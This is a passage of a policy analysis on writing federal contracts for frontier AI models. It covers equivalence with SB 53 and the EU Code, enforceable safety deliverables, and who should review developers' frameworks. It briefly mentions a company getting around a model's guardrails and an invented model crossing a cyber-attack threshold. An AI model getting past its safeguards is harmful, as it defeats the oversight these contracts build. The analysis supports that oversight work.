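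A strict definition of equivalence may lead suppliers to seek full authorisation instead, as Microsoft's experience suggests. In May 2024, a Microsoft post, *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (carleysalmon 2024), explained how defence contractors could request the evidence for Office 365 GCC High, a version of its office software for government work. The service had full FedRAMP authorisation by the end of that year. Microsoft may have wanted authorisation anyway, but a supplier has little reason to use an equivalence route that is harder than the ordinary one.

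GSA's 2026 AI clause has a more modest equivalence term. It is easier to apply because the contracting officer only has to check one report for the required facts, rather than compare two regimes. Mondaq reports that, for FedRAMP-authorised systems, a contractor can satisfy the clause's notice duty with a report it already files under FedRAMP or other federal cybersecurity rules. The report must contain substantially the same information, and the contracting officer must receive it at the same time.

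### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI asked California for a much broader equivalence rule. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI expected to qualify on both grounds, because it had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI.

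Lehane argued that national bodies can run tests that a state can't, including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a good reason to accept CAISI's test results as evidence about a model, but a weaker reason to accept the testing agreement itself, because a developer could sign it without having a capability threshold or a plan for responding to a bad result. Similarly, a signature on the Code only shows that the developer has promised to follow it.

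*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique published on Substack, describes the request as "regulatory arbitrage", an attempt to choose more convenient rules. This criticism is hard to sustain against the Code, whose contents are stricter than SB 53's on most points, but it is more persuasive against the testing agreements.

Newsom does not appear to have replied to the letter directly, but the law he signed that September did not include OpenAI's rule. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) says that if Washington adopted national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", further action would be needed to align the two. Newsom cited SB 53's pathway for incident reports as its way of doing this. He encouraged the Legislature to align with any later federal standards without lowering SB 53's "high bar", and mentioned neither the Code nor CAISI. In effect,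 California was willing to defer to a federal standard of equal strength, but none existed yet.

By June 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach and wanted Congress to base a federal law on the California, New York and Illinois laws. The federal law would then override state laws on the same risks.

### Terms for a federal equivalence clause

A federal clause can avoid the Pentagon's early vagueness and its later all-or-nothing test by accepting another regime one element at a time. If the accepted regime were the EU Code, the terms could be:

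1. The agency accepts the Code's Safety and Security chapter, in the edition attached to the contract.
2. One federal technical office decides which elements of the federal list the chapter satisfies. It publishes its decision, and every contracting officer uses it.
3. The developer gives the agency the framework and model report that it sent to the AI Office. Both must cover the version of the model that the agency is buying. A signature on the Code is not enough.
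4. An annex covers every federal element that the chapter leaves out or treats too weakly.
5. A breach of an accepted element is a breach of the contract, whether or not the EU takes action.
6. Acceptance ends if the technical office finds that the EU has weakened the chapter or stopped enforcing it. The developer then has 90 days to satisfy the federal list directly.

A fixed edition protects the agency from changes in the Code's wording, but it can't preserve the outside enforcement that made acceptance attractive, so the agency also needs the sixth term. Developers might also rewrite their main documents to suit a weaker Code, and those documents would then lack the evidence the agency needs.

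The 90 days are only an example. A developer with good test results might need less time, while one that must find an outside evaluator could need more. During that period, the elements the developer had already promised should stay in force.

### What three developers would still owe

Three hypothetical developers are bidding for the same federal contract. Developer A is subject to SB 53 and follows the Code. Developer B is subject to SB 53 but sells only in the United States. Developer C also sells only in the United States and has raised billions of dollars, but its revenue is too low for SB 53 to require a framework. If each did only what its existing rules require, it would still need the following to satisfy the federal list.

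| Part of the federal list | Developer A: both regimes | Developer B: SB 53 only | Developer C: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Annex only | Annex only, though a long one | The whole document |
| Thresholds and tests | A threshold for automated AI research | Measurable thresholds in every domain, with test conditions | Same as B |
| Safeguards | Pass marks set before testing, and a bar on delivery until the safeguards pass | Same as A | Same as A |
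| Weight security | Protection against hostile states, and an independent attempt to break in | Same as A, plus clear coverage of models already on sale | Same as B |
| Internal use | Monitoring rules, and copies of the summaries sent to California | Same as A | Monitoring rules and its own risk summaries |
| Incidents and changes | Notice to the contracting officer by the contract's deadlines, and a marked copy of changes before they take effect | Same as A, plus a broader definition of an incident | Same as B |

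Developer A has to add something for every row of the table, but it avoids more work than the number of rows implies. The most demanding work is running the tests and justifying the thresholds, and the agency would accept most of that from the developer's EU documents. The annex would consist largely of commitments and notices.

Developer B would save much less. Its framework might have only one vague sentence on thresholds, so accepting SB 53 compliance in place of the federal threshold requirement would defeat the purpose of the list. If B had written a stronger framework than California requires, it could submit the stronger parts as meeting the federal list directly. The agency would then be accepting the text itself, and SB 53 compliance would add only some assurance that B has a legal reason to follow it.

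Developer C would need more time, since it has to start from the beginning. But it shouldn't get a weaker list, because its model may be just as dangerous as A's.

Real companies won't always fit these categories. Meta, for instance, is subject to the EU's AI Act but hasn't signed the Code. An agency could accept equivalent documents from Meta on the same terms, and otherwise treat it like Developer B.

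### Obstacles to naming another government's rules

The Trump administration opposes state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court. A clause that named SB 53 as an acceptable standard would give federal recognition to such a law. The clause could also become obsolete if Congress overrode state laws, as OpenAI proposes, because a developer would then be relying on compliance with a law that no longer bound it.

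GSA's disclosure rule creates a different conflict. The March 2026 draft would have made contractors disclose whether they had modified or configured an AI system to comply with "any non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". This could have meant only foreign governments, or every government other than the US federal one, including California's. According to MeriTalk, the final clause covers changes made at a foreign government's request or to comply with foreign government requirements, so contractors don't have to disclose a change made only for SB 53.

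A change made for the EU Code probably counts, although a contractor could argue that a voluntary code isn't a requirement. If a developer strengthened its model's refusals of biological questions to meet the Code, the contractor might have to disclose the change as foreign influence under one clause and present it as proof of safety under another. The disclosure rule doesn't ban such changes, but bidders may fear that evaluators will penalize them for disclosing one. The equivalence clause should therefore state that a disclosed change won't count against a bidder if the change also satisfies a federal element. The annex could list these changes, which would also help integrators, who may depend on the model's provider for this information, according to Legal 500.

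The remaining obstacle is delegation, in which a federal agency hands its own decision to someone else. If a contract accepted the Code "as amended", EU officials could change a US federal requirement without any US official agreeing to it. The law on delegation is more developed for regulations than for contracts. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Federal Communications Commission could not hand state commissions a decision that Congress had given to it. But the court also recognised that an agency may sometimes make another government's decision a reasonable condition of its own approval. A clause that specifies the edition and has a federal office decide whether it is equivalent should be much easier to defend than one that accepts whatever California or the EU decides.

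A drafter who expects these objections to defeat the clause could avoid naming other regimes. The contract would instead accept any existing document, written for any purpose, that contains a required element in the required form. Developer A could still submit its EU model report, and no federal official would have to endorse the Code. Government reviewers would have more work, however, because they would have to check each developer's documents separately instead of relying on one published decision about the Code.

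## Turning each element into a deliverable that can be checked

An agency can judge a developer's documents only if the contract requires the developer to submit them and allows the agency to reject them. Federal contracts do this through deliverables, which the contractor must supply by a set date and in a form that the government can accept or reject. Agencies have long bought drawings, test reports and manuals as deliverables, and they could buy a frontier safety framework the same way.

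### How a contract makes a document enforceable

The Defense Department has the most formal system. Its contracts can include a data requirements list, with an entry for each document the contractor must deliver. Each entry shows when the document is due, who receives it and whether the government must approve it. The entry normally refers to a data item description, a separate page that sets the document's content and format. Civilian agencies often put the same information in a table in the statement of work.

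When a document arrives, an official compares it with the description and accepts or rejects it in writing. The contractor has a set period to correct a rejected document, usually at its own expense. If the contractor fails to correct it, the contract provides a remedy. For example, one standard Defense Department clause lets the contracting officer withhold up to 10 percent of the contract price until the contractor delivers acceptable technical data.

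Each step depends on the others. An officer needs an item description to show that a two-page framework is defective, and a right of rejection to refuse it without starting a general dispute about performance.

The Energy Department's May 2026 acquisition letter, which implements the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on unbiased AI, contains a clause with several of these steps. If the contractor materially fails to comply, the government may send a written notice, and the contractor must then submit and carry out a corrective plan within a "specified cure period". If that fails, the government may withhold payment on the affected deliverables, suspend some of the AI's functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation or pursue termination.

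That sequence would work for a framework, but the clause has gaps that a drafter should fill. It doesn't set the length of the cure period, and it requires the contractor to provide red-teaming information and evaluation records only if the government asks for them. It also requires the basic documentation "at no additional cost", so a contractor could argue that a missing document has no price and the government therefore has no payment to withhold. A framework contract should tie each document to a stated share of the regular fee.

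### Asking for records

It is hard to tell whether a contractor has broken a promise to have a process. Under the Energy Department's clause, for example, the contractor must maintain a process for sorting and addressing users' reports of bad outputs. A company with one employee who occasionally reads those reports could claim to have such a process. If the company had to deliver a log with the date of each report, the action taken and the date of the reply, the officer could see if half the reports had waited three months.

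| Promise to have a process | Promise to produce its record |
|---|---|
| Test new models for severe risks | The tasks, scores, dates and access given to testers for every test |
| Review each release | The signed decision, with reasons and any written dissent |
| Monitor for dangerous use | A log of alerts, with the time each began and how staff resolved it |
| Be ready to respond to incidents | Notes from the last drill, including how long it took to reach someone who could shut the model down |

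The contract has to require the developer to create these records as well as share them. In its March 2026 draft, GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A developer that never wrote up its biological tests would have had nothing to hand over and arguably would not have broken the clause.

Records have limits too. Even a genuine record may describe a poor test. A company can also fill in a form after the fact, so the most useful records are the ones the work itself produces, such as time-stamped logs and samples of the model's answers.

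### A worked contract

In this invented example, a federal office that protects the power grid buys three years of access to Heron 4, a model that looks for flaws in utilities' software. The developer, Marlow, runs the model on its own servers and charges $1 million a month. The office orders through GSA, so GSA's AI clause also applies.

The contract lists six deliverables, and a periodic adherence report would be a seventh. The deadlines are examples, although some match those in GSA's clause.

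| Deliverable | Content | Due | Acceptance criterion | Who sees it | If the office rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Every minimum element, with an index to the page for each | With the bid | Each index entry leads to a passage in the required form | Contracting officer and technical reviewers; the public sees a redacted copy | No award until Marlow corrects it |
| 2. Model report | Tests against each threshold, samples, safeguard results and the signed release decision | 30 days before Marlow supplies a new model | Every threshold has a result, every test met the framework's conditions and every required safeguard reached its pass mark | Same as item 1 | Ten working days to add information, or 30 to repeat a test; the office stays on the old model |
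| 3. Notice of framework changes | Marked copy, reasons, and the current model's results under the old and new thresholds | 30 days before the change | Marlow has marked and explained every change | Same as item 1 | The old text still governs the contract |
| 4. Threshold notice | The model, the test result and the controls now in place | Two working days after a crossing or an inconclusive test | The notice identifies the test and the officer responsible | Contracting officer, reviewers and the office's security staff | One working day to complete it; the office may suspend use |
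| 5. Incident notice | What happened, which models and safeguards were involved, and what Marlow has done | 72 hours after discovery, with daily updates until Marlow contains the incident and a final report 30 days later | Every field has an answer or "not yet known"; the final report gives the cause and includes the logs | Same as item 4 | Ten working days to correct the final report, then 10 percent of the monthly fee withheld |
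| 6. Update log | Every change too small to need a model report, with test scores | Monthly, with the invoice | The log includes every version the office used | The official who monitors the contract | The office pays 90 percent of the invoice until Marlow corrects the log |

The criterion for the first incident notice is deliberately easy to meet, because if an officer could reject the notice for not stating a cause, Marlow would have a reason to investigate for a week before telling anyone.

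Item 5 also has to define an incident more broadly than GSA's final clause does, which Mondaq describes as limited to incidents that may affect government data. A thief could copy Heron's weights without touching government data.

In June 2027, Marlow delivers a report on Heron 5, which it wants to supply in July. The framework requires at least 20 working days of cyber testing, but the report shows that the testers stopped after eight. The officer rejects the report. She only has to compare the two numbers, so she doesn't need to prove that Heron 5 is dangerous or understand how the attacks work.

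Marlow repeats the test in full. This time Heron 5 builds a working attack on one of five fully updated systems. Under the framework, a single success crosses the threshold, so Marlow sends a threshold notice within two days and tests its filters against the pass mark it had set in advance. The filters pass in September, and the officer accepts the corrected report. The office switches to Heron 5 two months late, having used and paid for Heron 4 in the meantime.

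If Marlow had instead ignored the rejection, the office could have withheld $100,000 a month. A company with billions in revenue might hardly notice that, but it would also have to keep running the old model.

Termination would cost more. According to Will, if an order is terminated for cause, GSA's final clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 percent of that order. If the office ordered one year at a time, the cap would be $3 million.

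Once the government accepts a deliverable, it can normally make later claims only for hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes, so the contract should also state that accepting a report doesn't certify the model as safe. If the office misses its deadline, the contract should let Marlow appeal to a senior official and recover the extra cost of keeping Heron 4 running, but not treat silence as approval.

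### Two clauses before and after redrafting

A drafter in a hurry might write this clause on testing:

> The Contractor shall maintain appropriate processes for evaluating new models for severe risks and shall share relevant results with the Government upon request.

Marlow decides what is appropriate and relevant, and the officer has to know that a test took place before asking for its results. A clause based on the table would read:

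> At least 30 days before supplying a new model, the Contractor shall deliver a Model Report that meets Item Description 2. Within 15 working days, the Contracting Officer shall accept the report or reject it in writing with reasons. The Contractor shall not supply the model under this contract until the Contracting Officer expressly accepts the report.

A clause on the framework itself might begin like this:

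> The Contractor shall comply with its published frontier safety framework, as amended from time to time.

Marlow could delete a promise on Monday and be in full compliance on Tuesday. The redrafted clause fixes a version but lets improvements in:

> The Contractor shall comply with version 5.2 of its framework, dated 4 January 2027 and attached to this contract. A change that only makes a duty stricter takes effect on the day the Contractor delivers it under Item 3. Any other change takes effect only after the Contracting Officer accepts it in writing. The parties shall assess each change separately.

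### Freezing a version of the framework

Barring all changes to the framework would protect the agency from a weaker version, but it would also keep outdated tests in place. The redrafted clause mostly avoids this problem because the officer can accept a better test in a short letter.

The last sentence of the clause addresses rewrites like Anthropic's, which dropped one promise and added new reports. A developer could present such a rewrite as stricter overall. If the officer assesses each change separately, the new reports apply at once and the old promise stays in force until the officer agrees to drop it.

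Some changes are neither stricter nor looser. For example, Marlow might replace a threshold based on how many systems the model can attack with one based on how much time it saves a skilled attacker. The clause requires acceptance for such changes, which is the safer default.

Freezing works well for duties that concern the model the agency receives, such as the bar on supply, but poorly for duties that concern company-wide conduct. A developer can't pause training for one customer and continue for everyone else. If the developer abandons a company-wide promise, the agency can realistically only negotiate or terminate, so the contract should let it terminate without a penalty.

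The agency may also want a stricter framework before the contract ends. Under the standard terms for commercial purchases, both parties must agree in writing to any change, so the contracting officer can't impose one. The agency has the most influence when it decides whether to extend the contract for another year. The Energy Department already tells its officers to add the unbiased-AI clause to existing contracts by then, where practicable.

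The contract should attach the framework as a file, because a web address may lead to a different text a year later.

### Models that change during the contract

Developers often adjust a model without changing its name, so the contract has to define which adjustments need a new report. The Energy Department's clause requires advance notice of material changes "reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality, or safety of outputs", but it leaves the contractor to judge first which changes qualify and does not specify how many days' notice to give. GSA's final clause is more specific about replacing a model, requiring 30 days' notice, but a developer could substantially retrain a model and argue that it was still the same one.

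For Heron, the contract could require a full report if Marlow does any of the following:

- trains a new base model
- changes the existing model in a way that raises its score on any threshold test by more than five percentage points
- gives the model a new kind of tool or access, such as the ability to run code on outside systems
- removes or weakens a safeguard

Everything else would go in the monthly log. Marlow would have to rerun a short set of threshold tests after each round of training to know which rule applied. The contract should also require a dated version number for each release, and Marlow shouldn't redirect the office's requests to a new version until the officer has accepted any report that version needs. Otherwise the office might use a different model from the one it tested.

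An agency also needs time to compare models. GSA's March draft would have required the contractor to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a successor alongside the old model for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. According to Legal 500, the final clause requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of learning that a provider is retiring a model, and to make best efforts to provide access to its successor.

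That rule could undermine the bar on supply. If Marlow retired Heron 4 in June 2027, the office would have to choose between accepting a deficient report and losing the tool. The contract should therefore require Marlow to keep the old model available until 90 days after the officer accepts its successor's report. If the old model turned out to be dangerous, an exception would be needed, and the framework's restricted mode would apply.

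Integrators complicate all of these deadlines because they may learn of a change late. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting a government contract. An integrator can't write a model report for such a provider. Before bidding, the integrator should get the developer's written agreement to send each document directly to the agency. The developer's deadline would start at the event, and the integrator's would start when it learned of the event.

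### Trade secrets and redactions

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of these documents private. A report on biological tests might show an attacker which steps a model can help with, and a description of a filter might help someone get around it. Both documents would also interest competitors.

In a framework contract, a trade secret exemption like the one Crowell & Moring found in GSA's June draft could let a developer avoid most of the requirement by calling its test tasks, scores and attack methods trade secrets and delivering little more than a table of contents. The contract should allow limits on who can read a document containing trade secrets and where, but still require the developer to deliver it.

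Marlow could prepare a public copy, and a full copy for the office. Reviewers would read the most hazardous pages on Marlow's premises, and Marlow would keep those pages unchanged in case of a dispute. Marlow would have to log each redaction in the public copy, giving the page, the kind of information removed and the reason. The officer would apply the acceptance criteria only to the full text, so a redaction could not hide a missing test from the officer.

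The agency has to protect what it receives. GSA's March draft barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documentation unless the law specifically required it, and a drafter could copy that rule. Outside reviewers should sign confidentiality agreements and have no financial ties to competing developers.

Attaching the framework to the contract carries a small risk of disclosure for the developer. A federal statute protects most competitive proposals from public records requests, but not a proposal that becomes part of the contract. To withhold it, the agency would then have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The simplest solution is to attach the public framework and keep sensitive test details in a separate document that the contract identifies by date and version.

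### Making a breach material to payment

The Energy Department's clause makes the Unbiased AI Principles and the transparency duties "material requirements of performance". The government is obliged to accept deliverables and pay for them only if the contractor complies. A drafter could use the same wording for a framework. The agency could then more easily refuse to pay, and a contractor that knowingly sought payment while hiding a breach would face a greater risk under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

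In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether it is material, but not decisive. If the government regularly pays in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material. An agency that declared every deadline material and then paid despite six late reports would also weaken its argument that serious breaches are material.

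Vague duties are a poor basis for such a heavy penalty. After GSA removed most of the unbiased-AI wording from its clause, Tillipman said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted requirements that contractors and the educated public could understand. A developer facing triple damages over a phrase such as "acceptable risk" might raise its price, decline to bid or write a framework that committed it to as little as possible.

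The contract with Marlow should therefore declare only a few duties material:

- not supplying a new model before the officer accepts its report
- reporting test results truthfully and completely
- sending threshold and incident notices on time

Marlow could correct a late log or a missing page number without raising a question of fraud. The officer should respond in writing to every known breach of a material duty, even if the agency decides to keep paying because it needs the model. In the letter, the officer should explain that decision and reserve the government's rights. The letter would help show later that the agency cared about the breach, though a long series of such letters would become less convincing.

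### When the contract and the framework conflict

An analyst at the grid office asks Heron to write a working attack on a flaw in the office's own control software. The task is lawful and useful, but Marlow's framework requires a filter that blocks such requests. The contract has to state whether blocking the request counts as a safeguard or a failure to perform.

GSA's March draft would have made a refusal look like a failure. GSA proposed that an AI system must not refuse to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals trained into the model could probably have stayed. A separate filter would have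 had less protection, even though it is easier to adjust for a trusted user.

A developer chooses most of what its framework contains, which would have weakened any argument that the framework isn't discretionary once a law or contract requires it. The draft also gave the clause priority over any conflicting vendor policy. The parties could still have negotiated an exception, because the draft let them revise, for a particular order, the paragraph containing the refusal ban.

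GSA removed the ban in June, along with the licence to use the system for any lawful government purpose. Pullin and colleagues explain that the revised licence covered only the purposes in the contract and the commercially available features needed for them. The published accounts of the final clause don't mention the ban returning, though a drafter should check the clause itself. GSA also requires notice when a change weakens safety guardrails, which suggests it expects models to have them.

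The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If Marlow had only published its framework, the clause would therefore override it wherever the two conflicted. They could conflict over monitoring. Will reports that the clause gives security and support providers access to government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. If Marlow's framework requires staff to read suspicious conversations, they may not know whether they can read the office's conversations.

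Mondaq reports that the final clause makes an exception for applicable law, regulation and mandatory government contract clauses. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so Marlow might rely on that exception. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Each text would then defer to the other, and it would be unclear which applied.

Attaching the framework to the contract helps, but it may not be enough. The standard commercial terms have ranked attachments near the bottom of the order of precedence, while GSA's June draft put its clause in the top tier. The contract needs an express rule, such as this one:

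> 1. A refusal, filter or restriction is not a breach of this contract if the accepted framework requires it for a capability threshold. No other term requires the Contractor to remove it.
> 2. The Contractor shall not refuse a lawful task within the scope of this contract because of any other policy, unless it disclosed that policy before award.
> 3. If a required safeguard blocks a task the Government needs, the Contracting Officer may request access for vetted users under the framework. The Contractor shall grant the request or explain its refusal within two working days.
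> 4. The Contractor may strengthen a safeguard immediately if it tells the Contracting Officer within 24 hours. It may weaken one only under Item 3.
> 5. Contractor staff may read Government Data when the framework's monitoring rules require it, and shall log each instance.
> 6. This rule prevails over any conflicting term, including GSAR 552.239-7001. It does not override applicable law.

The last paragraph may need approval from above the contracting officer. GSA's June draft allowed adjustments to its clause only with the officer's written authorisation. A drafter should check whether the final text still lets the officer authorise them. If it doesn't, GSA would probably have to approve a deviation.

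Under this rule, the analyst's request would go to Marlow's programme for vetted defenders, and the office would have an answer in two days. Marlow couldn't refuse to analyse drone footage of a substation just because it disliked government surveillance, unless it had disclosed a policy against such work before the contract was awarded. Agencies already collect vendors' acceptable use policies, so the disclosure would take little extra work.

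A developer might try to protect such a policy by moving it into the framework. The first paragraph prevents this by covering only safeguards linked to a capability threshold, and the officer can reject a threshold unrelated to the risks on the federal list.

The second paragraph is the most contentious because it favours the government in a dispute over who controls how a model is used. A drafter who wants only to protect safety measures can leave it out, and the licence would then determine which other tasks the model must perform.

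## Who should review the framework

A contracting officer can reject a report because the testers stopped after eight days instead of 20, but she probably can't tell whether 20 days was long enough or whether the developer set its threshold sensibly. Those questions need a technical reviewer, whom the contract should name before award. The candidates are the agency that buys the model, CAISI, and government-accredited private assessors, though none of them could do the whole job today.

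### Adequacy and compliance are separate jobs

An adequacy review assesses the framework itself, and a compliance review assesses whether the developer followed it. A developer could pass either review and fail the other. In the invented contract for Heron, Marlow counts one successful attack on five fully updated systems as crossing its cyber threshold. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether those five systems resemble the ones a power company runs. A compliance reviewer would ask whether Marlow tested for 20 days and whether the filters were on when it delivered the model.

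To judge whether a framework is adequate, a reviewer needs to know what attackers can do, how good current tests are and what other developers promise. The reviewer can do much of this work by reading, and has to repeat it only when the framework or the danger changes. Checking whether a developer follows its framework requires logs, staff interviews and sometimes access to the model, and continues for as long as the contract does.

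Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that checking compliance also requires both testing the model and inspecting the company. Testing can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing. But an agency that receives only test scores from a government laboratory would miss a developer's failure to run its own tests, which only an inspection of the company can reveal.

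| | Buying agency | CAISI | Accredited private assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows how it will use the model, but rarely how to test it | Has tested many frontier models, but has no public record of judging frameworks | Some strong specialists, but few firms that could cover every risk |
| Access | Whatever the contract gives it | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements | Whatever the developer allows, unless a law or contract requires more |
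| Independence | Wants the product, and may be in a dispute with the seller | Takes no fees from developers for its reviews, but is open to White House pressure | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
| Capacity | Very little in most agencies | One small team for the whole government | Little now, though demand could increase it |
| Cost | Each agency pays for the same work again | One public budget | Fees, which developers may add to their prices |
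| Accountability | A named officer decides, and bidders can protest | Congress can question it, but developers have no set route of appeal | The government could withdraw accreditation, once it has a system for granting it |

### The buying agency

Only the buying agency can reject a deliverable or end the contract. It also knows things an outside reviewer doesn't, such as whether the model will read classified files or control equipment. But it typically lacks experts, test environments and access to threat information, as Tillipman notes.

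The Defense Department reached a similar conclusion about cybersecurity. According to Schoemaker, expecting every office to have staff who could assess technical controls was unrealistic and made oversight ineffective. The department gave the work to its Defense Contract Management Agency, which set up a specialist assessment centre.

Programme managers inside the agency also have a conflict of interest. A manager who has promised a new tool by October has little reason to welcome a reviewer who wants another month of biological testing. The contracting officer should therefore base the final decision on a finding by someone outside the programme, and should have to record her reasons if she departs from it.

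### What CAISI can do

CAISI is the closest the government has to a central reviewer. It and its predecessor have had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as CIO Dive reported. The agreements let it test models before and after release, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by that May, according to UPI (2026). In March 2026 it signed a memorandum with GSA to support testing on USAi, the platform where federal agencies try out AI systems.

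These evaluations concern models. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, lists the office's tasks, including unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, voluntary agreements and guidelines. It doesn't mention judging whether a developer's thresholds are adequate or inspecting a developer's compliance. An agency that wants either would need a written arrangement with CAISI, perhaps an extension of GSA's memorandum.

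The agreements are also voluntary, so a supplier could withdraw during a contract. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the supplier to keep an agreement in force, and can also require it to let CAISI share its results with the agency. Suppliers outside the group of five, such as Meta and Amazon, would have to sign an agreement first.

CAISI's size is a more serious limit. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts the figure at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million.

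Reading frameworks would use only a small part of even the lower figure. If four specialists spent six weeks on each of twelve frameworks every year, the work would take 288 person-weeks, or six to seven full-time staff. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $2 million a year. These numbers are guesses, and scarce experts might cost more, but an adequacy review looks affordable. Testing every new model and inspecting every developer would cost far more.

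### CAISI's position at the end of 2026

The office's leadership has been unstable. In April the administration dismissed a new director within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

CAISI may also be losing its independence from the White House. In October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could mute findings to please the industry.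 Others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and influence.

In June, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the government acted on a report from another company, not on a systematic evaluation. The company had found a way around the model's guardrails and told officials who had played no part in earlier safety tests. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Both decisions may have been right, but an agency using the model had no finding to read and no way to tell what had changed.

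CAISI's reports have also become harder to see. In June, officials reportedly told the office to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The halt may have been partial, since CAISI's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released about a week after the reported halt. NIST's news list also shows that the office has since issued guidance on incidents. But in November the Associated Press still described the office as having stopped publishing its research.

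The agency's arrangement with CAISI should require a written finding, with reasons, that the contracting officer can cite and the developer can answer. CAISI does not have to publish it.

CAISI has another conflict of interest. Its stated tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An office that defends American developers abroad may find it awkward to declare one of their frameworks inadequate. A separate review team with its own head would reduce this problem but not remove it.

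### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Mintz's *AI* (2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary process in which a developer gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one that meets a classified threshold for cyber capability. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

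The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), not CAISI, decides which models are covered. That is defensible, because the NSA knows far more than a standards office about how foreign hackers work. But a designation would be a poor substitute for a framework review. It concerns cyber capability, so it wouldn't show whether the developer had a threshold for biological risks, or whether the model had good safeguards or any at all. Tillipman describes a designation as closer to a classified risk label than a seal of approval.

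Suppliers would also struggle to contest a designation, because they can't see the threshold and the order gives them no enforceable right to an explanation or an appeal. An officer can't fairly reject a bid for failing a standard the bidder has never seen. Even for the voluntary process, the White House finalised the terms in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

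A designation could still be a useful trigger for retesting. If the NSA tells a developer that its model is covered, the contract could require the developer to rerun its cyber tests and send the agency the results within 30 days, as far as classification rules allow.

### Laws and proposals that use outside auditors

Private assessors could supply people that the government can't hire. Several laws and proposals rely on them, but for quite different work.

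| Source | What the outsider does | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Checks compliance under government supervision, but never adequacy | A proposal |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Audits a large developer's safety practices every year | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifies developers' safety claims and reports an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | A bill in the House |
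| White House accord | Serves as an external auditor for each company that signed | A voluntary promise |

ARI would introduce private assessors in phases. At first, federal staff would examine every developer. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited assessor for each type of risk. In the last phase, the government would assign a second assessor for each type of risk. It would still conduct some examinations itself, so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the private firms' work.

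This sequence suits a federal buyer because it doesn't depend on firms that may never appear. ARI says no healthy market for this kind of verification exists yet, and it expects the government to need help mainly because of the volume of work.

The Illinois audits could help create a market, because they apply to the same few companies that would bid for federal contracts. From 2028, an agency could ask for a copy of the audit instead of ordering another one, but it would still need a separate adequacy review.

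The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to verify developers' safety, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. A drafter who wants to borrow from either bill should check whether it became law and in what form.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would send an assessor's warning to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether the model should reach the public at all. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, was reworking it in November to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session in January, its sponsors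 will have to introduce it again.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to news reports. No court can enforce the promise, and in November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies. A contract could give the promise some force by requiring any supplier that signed to send the agency its auditor's full report. It could also list the questions the auditor must answer.

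### Whether qualified assessors exist

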